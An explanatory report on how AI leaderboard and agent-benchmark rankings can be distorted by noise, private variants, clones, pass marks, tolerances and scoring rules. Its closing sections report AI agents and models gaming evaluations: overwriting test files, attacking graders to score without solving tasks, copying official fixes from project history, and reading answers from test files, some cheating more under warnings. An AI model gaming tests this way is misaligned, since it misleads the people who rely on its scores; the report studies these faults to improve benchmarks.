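M and N could each rank second, so their rank spreads overlap. But M's lowest plausible score is above N's highest, so M is ahead wherever the true scores fall within the intervals. The spreads overlap because of P. M is second if P beats it, and N is second if P finishes last, which can't both happen. Overlapping intervals always produce overlapping spreads, but as this case shows, the reverse isn't true.

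Checking whether intervals overlap is also an imperfect test, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Arena once correctly cited scores of 1069 and 1054, with margins of about 20 to 27 points, as an example of a difference within the expected noise. If the margins were 10 points and the errors independent, the intervals would still overlap, but the usual margin for the difference between the scores would be about 14 points, so the 15-point gap would count as significant. Comparing each pair directly, as Neuhof and Benjamini do for test scores, avoids this problem.

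### Unique ranks against shared ranks

The arena said the new ranks would be easier to interpret and would reflect uncertainty more accurately. Sample results that LMArena published with its ranking code allow a comparison of the two systems on real votes. The sample contains the ten highest-rated models, and the table shows the top seven. The last column uses the corrected formula and counts only the ten models in the sample.

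| Model | Rating | Interval | Old rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.1 | 1117.6–1130.5 | 1 | 1 | 1–1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1097.9 | 1082.0–1113.8 | 2 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093.3 | 1078.4–1108.3 | 2 | 3 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079.4 | 1072.9–1085.9 | 2 | 4 | 2–9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1078.1 | 1071.3–1084.9 | 2 | 5 | 2–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1074.8 | 1064.6–1085.1 | 2 | 6 | 2–10 |
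| DeepSeek-R1 | 1074.5 | 1067.2–1081.8 | 3 | 7 | 3–10 |

Under the old rule, five models with ratings up to 23 points apart would have shared second place, and any of their developers could have advertised that rank. The May preview of Gemini would have shared it partly because its interval was wide. DeepSeek-R1, rated 0.3 points below the preview, would have ranked lower because the upper end of its interval was 0.2 points too low.

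Raw ranks remove the advantage of having few votes. Suppose Cedar's true score is 1394 and Aster's is 1410, with the margins from the earlier example. If their errors are independent, Cedar would share first place about 60% of the time under the old rule, but its estimated score would be higher than Aster's less than 2% of the time.

Having few votes can still help a model under the current rule, but only by luck, because a noisy score is as likely to be too low as too high. The old rule favored every model whose score was uncertain. Luck becomes a bigger problem if a developer can test several versions of a model and publish the one that scores highest.

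Unique ranks make tiny differences look real. ChatGPT-4o is fifth and o3 is fourth, although only 1.3 points separate them and either could plausibly be anywhere from second to ninth. The rank spread shows this uncertainty, but a headline about the new number one model probably won't include it.

Shared ranks did not identify ties reliably either. Under the old system, two models with the same rank always had overlapping intervals, but models with overlapping intervals often had different ranks, as MiniMax's and DeepSeek's did. On balance the present system is better, because a model can no longer outrank a higher-scoring rival just by having fewer votes. It would be better if the site also marked which neighbouring models can be told apart from the votes.

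## Extra entrants and selective publication in arenas, 2025–2026

Because Arena now ranks models by score alone, a developer that enters more models has more chances to rank high by luck. It can test several versions privately and publish only the one that scores best, or list near-copies publicly and advertise whichever ranks highest. Extra entrants can also change the order of other models, because an arena estimates every model's strength from the same pool of votes.

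### A Llama 4 version made for voters

In 2025, a Llama 4 model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" reached a high place in the arena. It differed from the released version, and Meta had customized it to appeal to human voters. In an April 8 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made the customization clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the arena, and announced stricter rules.

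The customized model may have earned its votes fairly, but it was a mistake to treat its score as evidence about a different model with nearly the same name.

### Private tests before the launch

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the arena in March, just before launching Llama 4. They based the count on about 5,800 comparisons collected between January and March. In the same period, Google had ten private variants, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 variants on the arena's board for models that read images, bringing its total to 43.

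The arena let developers withdraw a private variant and see its results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues had no access to those results. Their count of private variants shows that Meta could have picked the best of many scores, but not how many points it gained by doing so.

To measure the effect of luck, the researchers, several of whom worked at Cohere, entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. The gap was due to luck, but a developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained four or five places without improving the model.

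They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so one version was probably better at winning votes.

### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a model deserves 1400 points, but its measured score is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 too low. A single entry averages 1400. With two identical entries, both come out low only a quarter of the time, so the better one averages

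¾ × 1405 + ¼ × 1395 = 1402.5.

With three entries the average is 1403.75. The model is the same in every case.

Real errors are closer to a normal curve, so the expected gain is the standard error of one score multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of entries. The table uses standard errors of 5 and 10.7 points. The first is roughly what 3,000 votes would give if a third of them were draws, and the second matches the margins for Aya-Vision-8B.

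| Identical entries | Factor | Gain, standard error 5 | Gain, standard error 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 24.1 |

The first few extra entries help most. Going from 27 to 50 adds only about one point when the standard error is 5.

Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck, so picking the highest score selects for both. Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 5. The highest measured score will be about 17 points above the variants' average. About 14 of those points come from a real advantage in winning votes, and about 3 from luck. If the standard error were also 10, the highest score would be about 22 points above the average, and half of that difference would be luck.

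### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

How much luck extra variants add depends on how similar their errors are. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra one adds less luck than an independent one would. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones. A lead that must be 1.64 standard errors with one try would then have to be roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

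The method was applied to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if its developer had tried only one version. In one of the other three, the third-ranked model's lead would stop being convincing if there were three or more hidden variants. On boards this crowded, hidden selection is often a secondary problem because the order is already uncertain without it.

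### The operators' reply and the revised paper

The main disagreement was about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues had first published a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a normal curve with an arbitrary spread. LMArena's own simulation started from real arena data and gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the rough calculation above.

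*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the original simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. The operators argue that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

The May 2025 revision of Singh and colleagues' paper simulates individual votes and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them. Its main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, though a summary box still has the old figure of about 100 points for ten variants. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes, luck accounts for only about 5 of those 27 points, so most of the simulated gain would come from real differences between the variants.

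The operators are therefore probably right that luck adds much less than the paper first suggested. But they were wrong to call the effect minimal, because a few points can matter when models are close. In the sample results that LMArena published with its ranking code, 10 extra points would have moved DeepSeek-R1 from seventh place to fourth. Testing many variants may also be unfair even when the differences between them are real, because a developer that tests 27 can choose the one the arena's voters like best, an advantage over a rival that tests only one. As the Llama 4 case showed, the version voters like best may not be the one the developer releases.

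The operators also answered these points:

- **Identical models.** They said the two Aya-Vision-8B scores were within the expected noise and that the paper had left out the confidence intervals. The revised version includes them. Both sides can be right here, since the experiment was meant to show what a developer could gain from noise.
- **Equal access.** They said any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism, but the large differences in use remain. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once.
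- **An unstated policy.** The operators had published rules for private testing on March 1, 2024. LMSYS (2024) explains there that developers may test unreleased models anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results privately. But in its reply LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording had left this unclear.
- **Open models.** The operators put open models' share at 40.9%, not 8.8%. The revised paper gives 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with only their weights public. Together these make 38.6%, so most of this dispute was about definitions.
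- **Training on arena data.** Singh and colleagues found that adding such data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. The operators pointed out that this was on Arena-Hard, where a judge model replaces human voters, so it doesn't show the same gain in the arena.
- **Unequal exposure.** On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, against a maximum of 3.3% for Reka. The operators replied that they show the best models more often to give users a better experience.

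### What changed in the arena's rules

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted neither recommendation. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple private variants "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena shares their results only with the developer. On another page, Arena defends the practice by arguing that AI companies already compare many versions privately and that the arena opens this process to the public.

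Arena did change its policy in other ways. Once it starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score. Arena also now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from comparisons. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though only 47 were officially listed as retired.

A developer that lists a model before its official release must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks. Arena also requires written confirmation that the listed and released versions are identical, and removes the model if they differ, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. The Arena policy of April 30, 2026 let a developer choose the system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for its public model. The current version no longer mentions this, so that smaller loophole also seems to have closed.

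Arena protects against lucky scores mainly by collecting new votes. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. LMArena originally planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

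New votes reduce an advantage that came from luck in earlier votes. If a model starts with a lucky 11-point advantage from 3,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, the expected advantage falls to 11 × 3,000 / 5,000, or 6.6 points. Discarding the old votes would remove it. Arena has discarded old votes at least once. According to its changelog, on July 12, 2026 it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards to count only votes from July 1 onward, with no reason listed. The policy doesn't require Arena to discard old votes for privately tested models.

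### A clone as an extra lottery ticket

Developers can benefit from luck through public listings as well as private testing. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied developers who publicly list several copies of a model and care only about the best result. Each copy collects its own votes, so each gives the developer another chance at a high score by luck.

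Suppose a model is truly 10 points behind its only close rival, and every score has a standard error of 5 points. One copy has about an 8% chance of finishing ahead. With five copies, the chance that at least one does rises to about 24%, assuming independent errors.

A new copy also changes the competition, because every other model now has to face it. This can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that the effect becomes small as the numbers of models and votes grow, and that adding a copy is worthwhile under these conditions:

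- The model has a reasonable chance of finishing first on leaderboards that matter to its developer.
- There is also a reasonable chance that none of the developer's models finishes first there.
- The arena has enough models, and enough votes for each pair.

The proof assumes that all voters share the same underlying preferences, that their votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that every pair of models receives the same number of votes. It doesn't establish how many models or votes are enough. More votes make a lucky win less likely, so the result mainly applies to models that remain very close.

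Hays and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulating votes, treating the scores on Arena's boards on January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. They gave one model up to five extra copies and recorded the best rank among them. One extra copy improved some models' ranks by about eight places on average on the boards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the main text board, which had more votes per pair.

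The models that gained most were just below a cluster of rivals with similar scores. The strongest models had little room to rise, and the weakest were too far behind the others to pass them. Nobody has observed an eight-place gain of this kind on a live leaderboard. The closest real evidence is a test with only two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

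Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and the arena lowers any score that contradicts that ranking. A model's corrected score is the lowest of its own score and the scores of all models its developer ranked above it.

| Developer's order | Score from votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar 1 | 1394 | 1394 |
| Cedar 2 | 1404 | 1394 |
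| Cedar 3 | 1388 | 1388 |

Cedar 2 gained 10 points by luck, but they don't count because its developer had ranked Cedar 1 higher. The developer has to choose its best copy in advance and can't benefit if another one does better. The arena doesn't need to know which models are copies, which would be hard to establish for models whose inner workings are secret.

Giving contradictory models their minimum score removes the expected gain from submitting two copies, because the bad luck in half the cases exactly cancels the good luck in the other half. If the arena instead gave them their average score, two copies with standard errors of 5 points would still produce an expected gain of about 1.4 points.

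Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain almost nothing by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, whichever ranking it submits. If all developers rank their own models correctly, the correction also never increases the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, although a few models still gained up to two places because the copies changed the competition. The overall ranking also became more accurate, unless the developers' own rankings contained many errors.

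A developer may have an incentive to submit a false ranking of its own models. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one has a chance of leading its category. If the developer ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model could lower the open one's score too. Correcting scores separately within each category removes this incentive, but the same two models could then appear in different orders on different boards.

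Developers may also be wrong about which of their models is better, so another version of the remedy ignores a developer's ranking when the models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Private testing could help too, as long as the arena uses only fresh votes for the public score.

The biggest practical problem is that the proof assumes all models enter together, while real arenas add them continuously. A developer could enter copies one after another, ranking each new one above the last, and stop when one did well. Arena would have to restrict this practice before it could rely on the guarantee.

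### Why Bradley–Terry scores behave like a Borda count

Luck disappears with enough votes, but an arena's ranking can still depend on who else enters. The reason lies in how the software fits Bradley–Terry scores. At the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually has. If each pair meets s times, then for model A with strength a,

A's wins = s × the sum of exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) over all its rivals, where b is the rival's strength.

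A greater strength means more predicted wins against the same opponents, so the model with more wins must also have the higher score. Counting wins across all opponents gives the Borda count. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry.

Bradley–Terry rankings match the Borda count exactly only when all pairs of models meet equally often, which they don't in a real arena. But the similarity explains why Bradley–Terry rankings, like the Borda count, are sensitive to which other models enter. In the example below, each pair of models receives 100 votes.

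| Model | Wins against the other | Wins against Cedar | Wins against Elm | Total | Total after a copy of Cedar enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 48 | 80 | 50 | 178 | 258 |
| Birch | 52 | 70 | 65 | 187 | 257 |

Birch leads at first. Aster does especially well against Cedar, so adding another model with the same results as Cedar puts Aster ahead, even though nobody has changed their mind about Aster or Birch.

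The order can change because Aster does better than Birch against one opponent and worse against another. If the win rates followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, Birch would do better than Aster against every opponent, and adding copies of any opponent would only increase Birch's lead.

### Adding copies of other models

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding copies of one model could raise another's rank, using a public set of just over 100,000 arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the existing entrant whose copies would help it most, added as many as ten copies of that entrant, and recalculated the ranking. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth, but most gains were between one and seven places.

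Fleisig and colleagues recalculated rankings from old votes and deliberately did not try the method on a live board. They assumed that each copy would have exactly the same results as the original. With about 67 votes per pair on average, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so some of the differences they exploited were probably luck. Ten real copies would each collect new votes instead of repeating that luck, so the 15-place gain probably overstates what a developer could achieve. Arena's main text board is also much larger, with more than five million votes.

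The simplest defence they suggest is to stop developers from submitting many similar models at once. They also tested a change to the formula based on the version of the Borda count used in the Pacific island state of Nauru. There, a voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point, the third gets a third of a point, and so on, so adding candidates near the bottom has little effect. For the arena, they gave more weight to wins by models that beat many others.

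This reduced the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The change therefore limits extreme cases without making the ranking more stable overall. Evidence from real elections is more encouraging. Researchers have documented parties in Kiribati nominating extra candidates to exploit the ordinary Borda count, but similar tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru.

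### Luck and differences in taste

Hays and colleagues assume that all voters have the same underlying preferences, so clones help only because there are too few votes, and collecting more votes solves the problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the case where there are plenty of votes but people want different things. Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem there, as the five-voter election with a near-copy of B showed.

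Their paper is about training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, which often uses the same Bradley–Terry formula. They consider approximate clones, which are answers that differ only slightly and that each person values almost equally. They prove that adding such an answer can substantially change the scores of the others, even if the data reflect the population's preferences perfectly.

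One proposal gives less weight to answers that resemble one another. In its example, all possible answers are points in a square, and three existing answers sit at three of the corners. Each existing answer's weight is the share of the square that is closer to it than to any other existing answer. One of the three has a weight of 0.375, and adding a near-copy beside it raises the pair's combined weight to 0.42. If every existing answer counted equally, the combined weight would rise from a third to a half.

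Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with descriptions of Paris, in which a language model played people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the scores under the weighted method. They chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is.

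Applying the weights to a leaderboard would require a measure of how similar two models are. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on which measure is chosen. A developer could try to make a near-copy look different under whatever measure the arena used.

Neither remedy covers both causes. If a developer enters a slightly weaker version of its model and truthfully ranks it second, You-Rank-We-Rank changes nothing when the votes agree with that order, even if the weaker version has lifted the better one above a rival because of differences in taste. The weights address that problem, but a developer with two copies can still advertise whichever one scores higher by luck.

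### Near-copies already on the boards

Live arenas already contain many closely related entries. In July 2026, for example, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text board twice, once at a "high" reasoning setting and once at "max". Both scores are useful to users because more reasoning usually costs more and takes longer. But each is a separate entrant with its own score, so the developer can advertise the better one.

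Fleisig and colleagues looked for the effect of such families in their set of real votes by removing one family at a time and checking whether the remaining models changed order. Some moved by one to four places. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of Google's Gemma 2 also each ranked two places higher when other models from their own family were present. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of the movement, but not all. These results are better evidence than the simulations for an effect of related models on real rankings, but they are not evidence that either company released related models for that purpose.

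## Pass marks, tolerances and default outcomes in agent tests, 2024–2026

An arena needs votes because its questions have no agreed right answer. Tests of AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps) usually don't need votes, because the evaluator's code can check the result, such as a booked flight, an edited web page or a repaired program. The score is still less objective than it looks, because it depends on what the code checks, how precisely it checks, and what it does when there is nothing to find.

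### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench tests how well agents handle customers' requests under a company's rules, with one set of tasks for an airline and another for a shop. At the end of each task, code compares the company's database with the state it should be in. In some tasks it also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies.

Some requests break the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, so it passes if the database is unchanged at the end, even if it never replied.

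Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35%. A second agent, which put the whole database into its reply, passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because a few tasks required only that certain text appear somewhere in the reply.

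The same default outcome can help an agent that does some real work. Suppose 38 of 100 tasks call for a refusal. One agent, Aster, attempts every task, and another, Birch, gives up whenever a task looks difficult.

| Agent | Passes on 62 solvable tasks | Passes on 38 refusal tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 31 | 18 | 49% |
| Birch | 15 | 38 | 53% |

Birch ranks first although it solves half as many of the solvable tasks as Aster. Its refusals may deserve some credit, since Aster made changes it should not have made. But the check can't distinguish an agent that knows the rules from one that gives up. Reporting the solvable and unsolvable tasks separately would at least show the difference.

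WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, had a milder form of the problem. Its text matching ignored anything an agent added to the right answer, so an agent could list many possible answers and pass if one was right. Its judge model accepted empty replies for tasks with no valid answer, and it could also be wrong about ordinary answers. When one question asked how long a walk and then a drive would take, the judge accepted a reply of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, although the right answer was 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in WebArena's marking raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

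A default outcome can lower scores too. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its checks looked for particular elements on live web pages. When the pages changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section broke, making the leading open agent's score on that section 28 points too low.

BIRD, a test of writing database queries, can fail a reasonable query when the data contains a tie. One task asks for details of the country with the smallest population. One reasonable query returns every country tied for smallest, and another returns only the first. The checker compares the results with those of a single reference query, so if there is a tie, one of the two fails.

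In software repair, the tests that decide a pass may miss some cases. In one SWE-bench task, a plotting program mishandled missing values. The test covered only rows in which both values were missing, so a repair passed even though it still failed when only one was missing. According to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

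Zhu and colleagues themselves corrected one test, the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench. Its code had detected one kind of database attack by looking for a SLEEP command in the database log, where a command could appear without running. That rule had inflated scores by 32.5%. Closing a shortcut in another check lowered agents' success rates by a further 10%.

### Kernels that pass on easy inputs

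A kernel is a small program that performs a calculation on a graphics processor. KernelBench tests whether a model can write a faster version of an existing calculation. It runs both versions on the same random inputs and compares the outputs.

The test varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or memory layout, so a kernel could pass and still fail on other valid inputs. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier project and found that the reported share of correct kernels was 31 points too high. The figure covers only that project, and another model's score could be inflated by more or less.

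On a few tasks, the inputs could not reveal a mistake. One task was to calculate relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If x is always between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, so a kernel that returns 0 without calculating anything passes.

Another was the mean of softmax(x). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. With 1,000 numbers, a kernel can return 0.001 every time without computing the softmax.

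### Numerical tolerance as a threshold

Computers round decimal numbers, so two correct kernels can give slightly different results. An evaluator therefore has to accept small differences. A common rule accepts an output y in place of the reference value r if

|y − r| ≤ a + b × |r|,

where a is a fixed tolerance and b a relative one. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. If every right answer lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. The softmax task above is an example, since 0 is within 0.01 of 0.001. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, removed tasks with such small outputs when it adapted KernelBench in 2025.

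A loose tolerance can help a model that doesn't know the tolerance exists, for instance if the model makes a kernel faster by using less precise arithmetic. Whether this is a real improvement depends on the user, because lower precision is often acceptable in a neural network, but an error of 0.01 can be serious in a scientific calculation.

Tolerances matter more when a program searches for the highest score, because the best-scoring solutions tend to be those that use up all the slack. Suppose ten equal circles must fit side by side in a strip of length 1 without overlapping. The largest possible radius is 0.05, so the ten radii add up to 0.5. If the checker allows neighbouring circles to overlap by ε, there are nine overlaps, and the radii can add up to

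0.5 + 4.5ε.

With ε at one millionth, the total is 0.5000045. On a leaderboard with seven decimals, this would be a new record, even though 0.5 is the best possible result. The evaluator can prevent this by shrinking the circles until none overlap and then scoring the smaller circles.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In this Google DeepMind system, language models write programs and keep improving those that score best. AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting a lenient verifier, such as one that tested a condition only at sample points when it should have held everywhere.

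A simple function shows how that can go wrong. Suppose f(x) must not be negative between 0 and 1, and the code checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = (x − 0.4)(x − 0.5)

passes every check, because it is 0 at 0.4 and 0.5 and positive at the other points. Halfway between those two it is −0.0025. Checking more points makes the dips smaller but does not rule them out. Interval arithmetic, which calculates bounds on a function over a whole range, can.

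### One success in four, or four out of four

Agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, so an evaluator has to decide how many tries to allow and how to count them. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tries, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k.

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If an agent passes 60% of the time and its tries are independent, its pass@4 is 97.4% and its pass^4 is 13.0%. A developer that reports this pass@4 beside a rival's single-try score gains 37 points without changing its model.

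The choice can also reverse the ranking of two models. Here Aster has a 60% chance of solving each task, while Birch always solves 55% of the tasks and never solves the others.

| Rule | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four tries | 60% | 55% |
| At least one success in four | 97.4% | 55% |
| Four successes in four | 13.0% | 55% |

An agent's average success rate alone is a poor guide to how many tasks it will pass at least once in several tries, or on every try. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each try at that last third, it would pass about 65% of all the tasks at least once in four tries and 35% all four times. An agent with an independent 50% chance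 on each try at every task would have the same average, but those figures would be 94% and 6%.

These figures are also hard to estimate from few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds on six of ten runs of a task. The standard method considers all 210 ways of choosing four of those runs. At least one run succeeds in 209 of them (99.5%), and all four succeed in 15 (7.1%). Assuming instead that each of four tries has an independent 60% chance of success gives 97.4% and 13.0%. The standard method is right on average over many repetitions, but teams that use different methods can't compare their results.

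Each rule suits a different use. A programmer who can test four suggested repairs needs only one that works, so pass@4 is a useful measure. An airline needs an agent that handles every customer correctly, so τ-bench reports pass^k. But requiring repeated success does not detect a null submission. The empty agent scores 38% on the airline tasks for every k, while a real agent's score can only fall as k rises.

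Requiring repeated success can also separate models that look nearly perfect on single tries. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try gets five independent tries in a row right about 86% of the time. At 99% per try, that rises to about 95%, so a two-point gap between models grows to nine points.

### Scoring "I don't know"

An evaluator also has to score a model that declines to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

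p − λ(1 − p).

With no penalty, λ is 0 and the expected score is p. A guess then pays whenever there is any chance that it is right. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the evaluator can set λ = t/(1 − t). The expected score becomes

p − t(1 − p)/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
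|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose this rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and suggest stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. They argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

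OpenAI, where most of the paper's writers worked, illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts the second model ahead. Most users would probably prefer the second model, which makes about a third as many errors.

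Dropping unanswered questions would also put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead, by 46% to 24%, but would reward skipping hard questions. The penalty avoids this because a skipped question scores zero but stays in the total.

The best threshold depends on the use, and using a single threshold for a leaderboard favours some models over others. A medical service might want 90% or more, while someone looking for ideas might accept 20%. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions separately lets readers apply their own penalty.

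### The Berkeley audits

Faults that let an agent read the answers or alter the grader usually have a much larger effect than faults in a scoring rule, such as giving full marks to an empty reply. SWE-Lancer, for example, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without completing any task.

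In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported attacks on eight agent benchmarks. Its program solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

The following month, the Berkeley paper *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ten benchmarks, including popular tests of software repair and web browsing. A coding agent searched each benchmark for weaknesses and built an attack. The attacks succeeded on nearly all tasks in nine of the ten, and the paper lists the main faults that allowed them.

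| Type of fault | Benchmarks where it was a main fault |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Grader trusts output that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Grader runs the agent's input as code | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Agent can reach the reference answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
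| Weak text matching | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-Bench |

Only the last two are scoring rules like those that let an empty agent pass τ-bench. The other four are failures to separate the agent from the grader or the answers, and every benchmark in the table had at least one of these four. The near-perfect scores are therefore mostly evidence about computer security, and only weak evidence of how much pass marks and tolerances distort ordinary results.

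The audit found 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Faults in scoring logic were common but usually hard to exploit on more than a few tasks. They can still affect rank, because one extra pass can break a tie for first place.

These attacks show what an agent could do, but they are not evidence that the models on the leaderboards did the same. The auditing agent could study each benchmark's code in advance, but Wang and colleagues limited the finished attack to information and actions available to a model during the test.

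They also tried to repair the benchmarks. One round of patches stopped almost all the original attacks, but when the auditing agent tried again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, attacks on those four worked on fewer than 10% of tasks, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable because their designs let the agent interfere with the grading. A rate of zero means only that this auditing agent found no further attack, and a different agent might find one.

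### Models that find the weaknesses themselves

Models also exploit such faults without being told to. Wang and colleagues describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. For about a quarter of its correct answers, the model had looked through the project's history and copied the official fix. Without copying, it would have scored between about 61% and 81.4%, depending on how many of those tasks it could have solved itself.

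*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how cheating affected the scores of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Cheating inflated one model's score about fivefold, so it could easily change the ranking. Explicit warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

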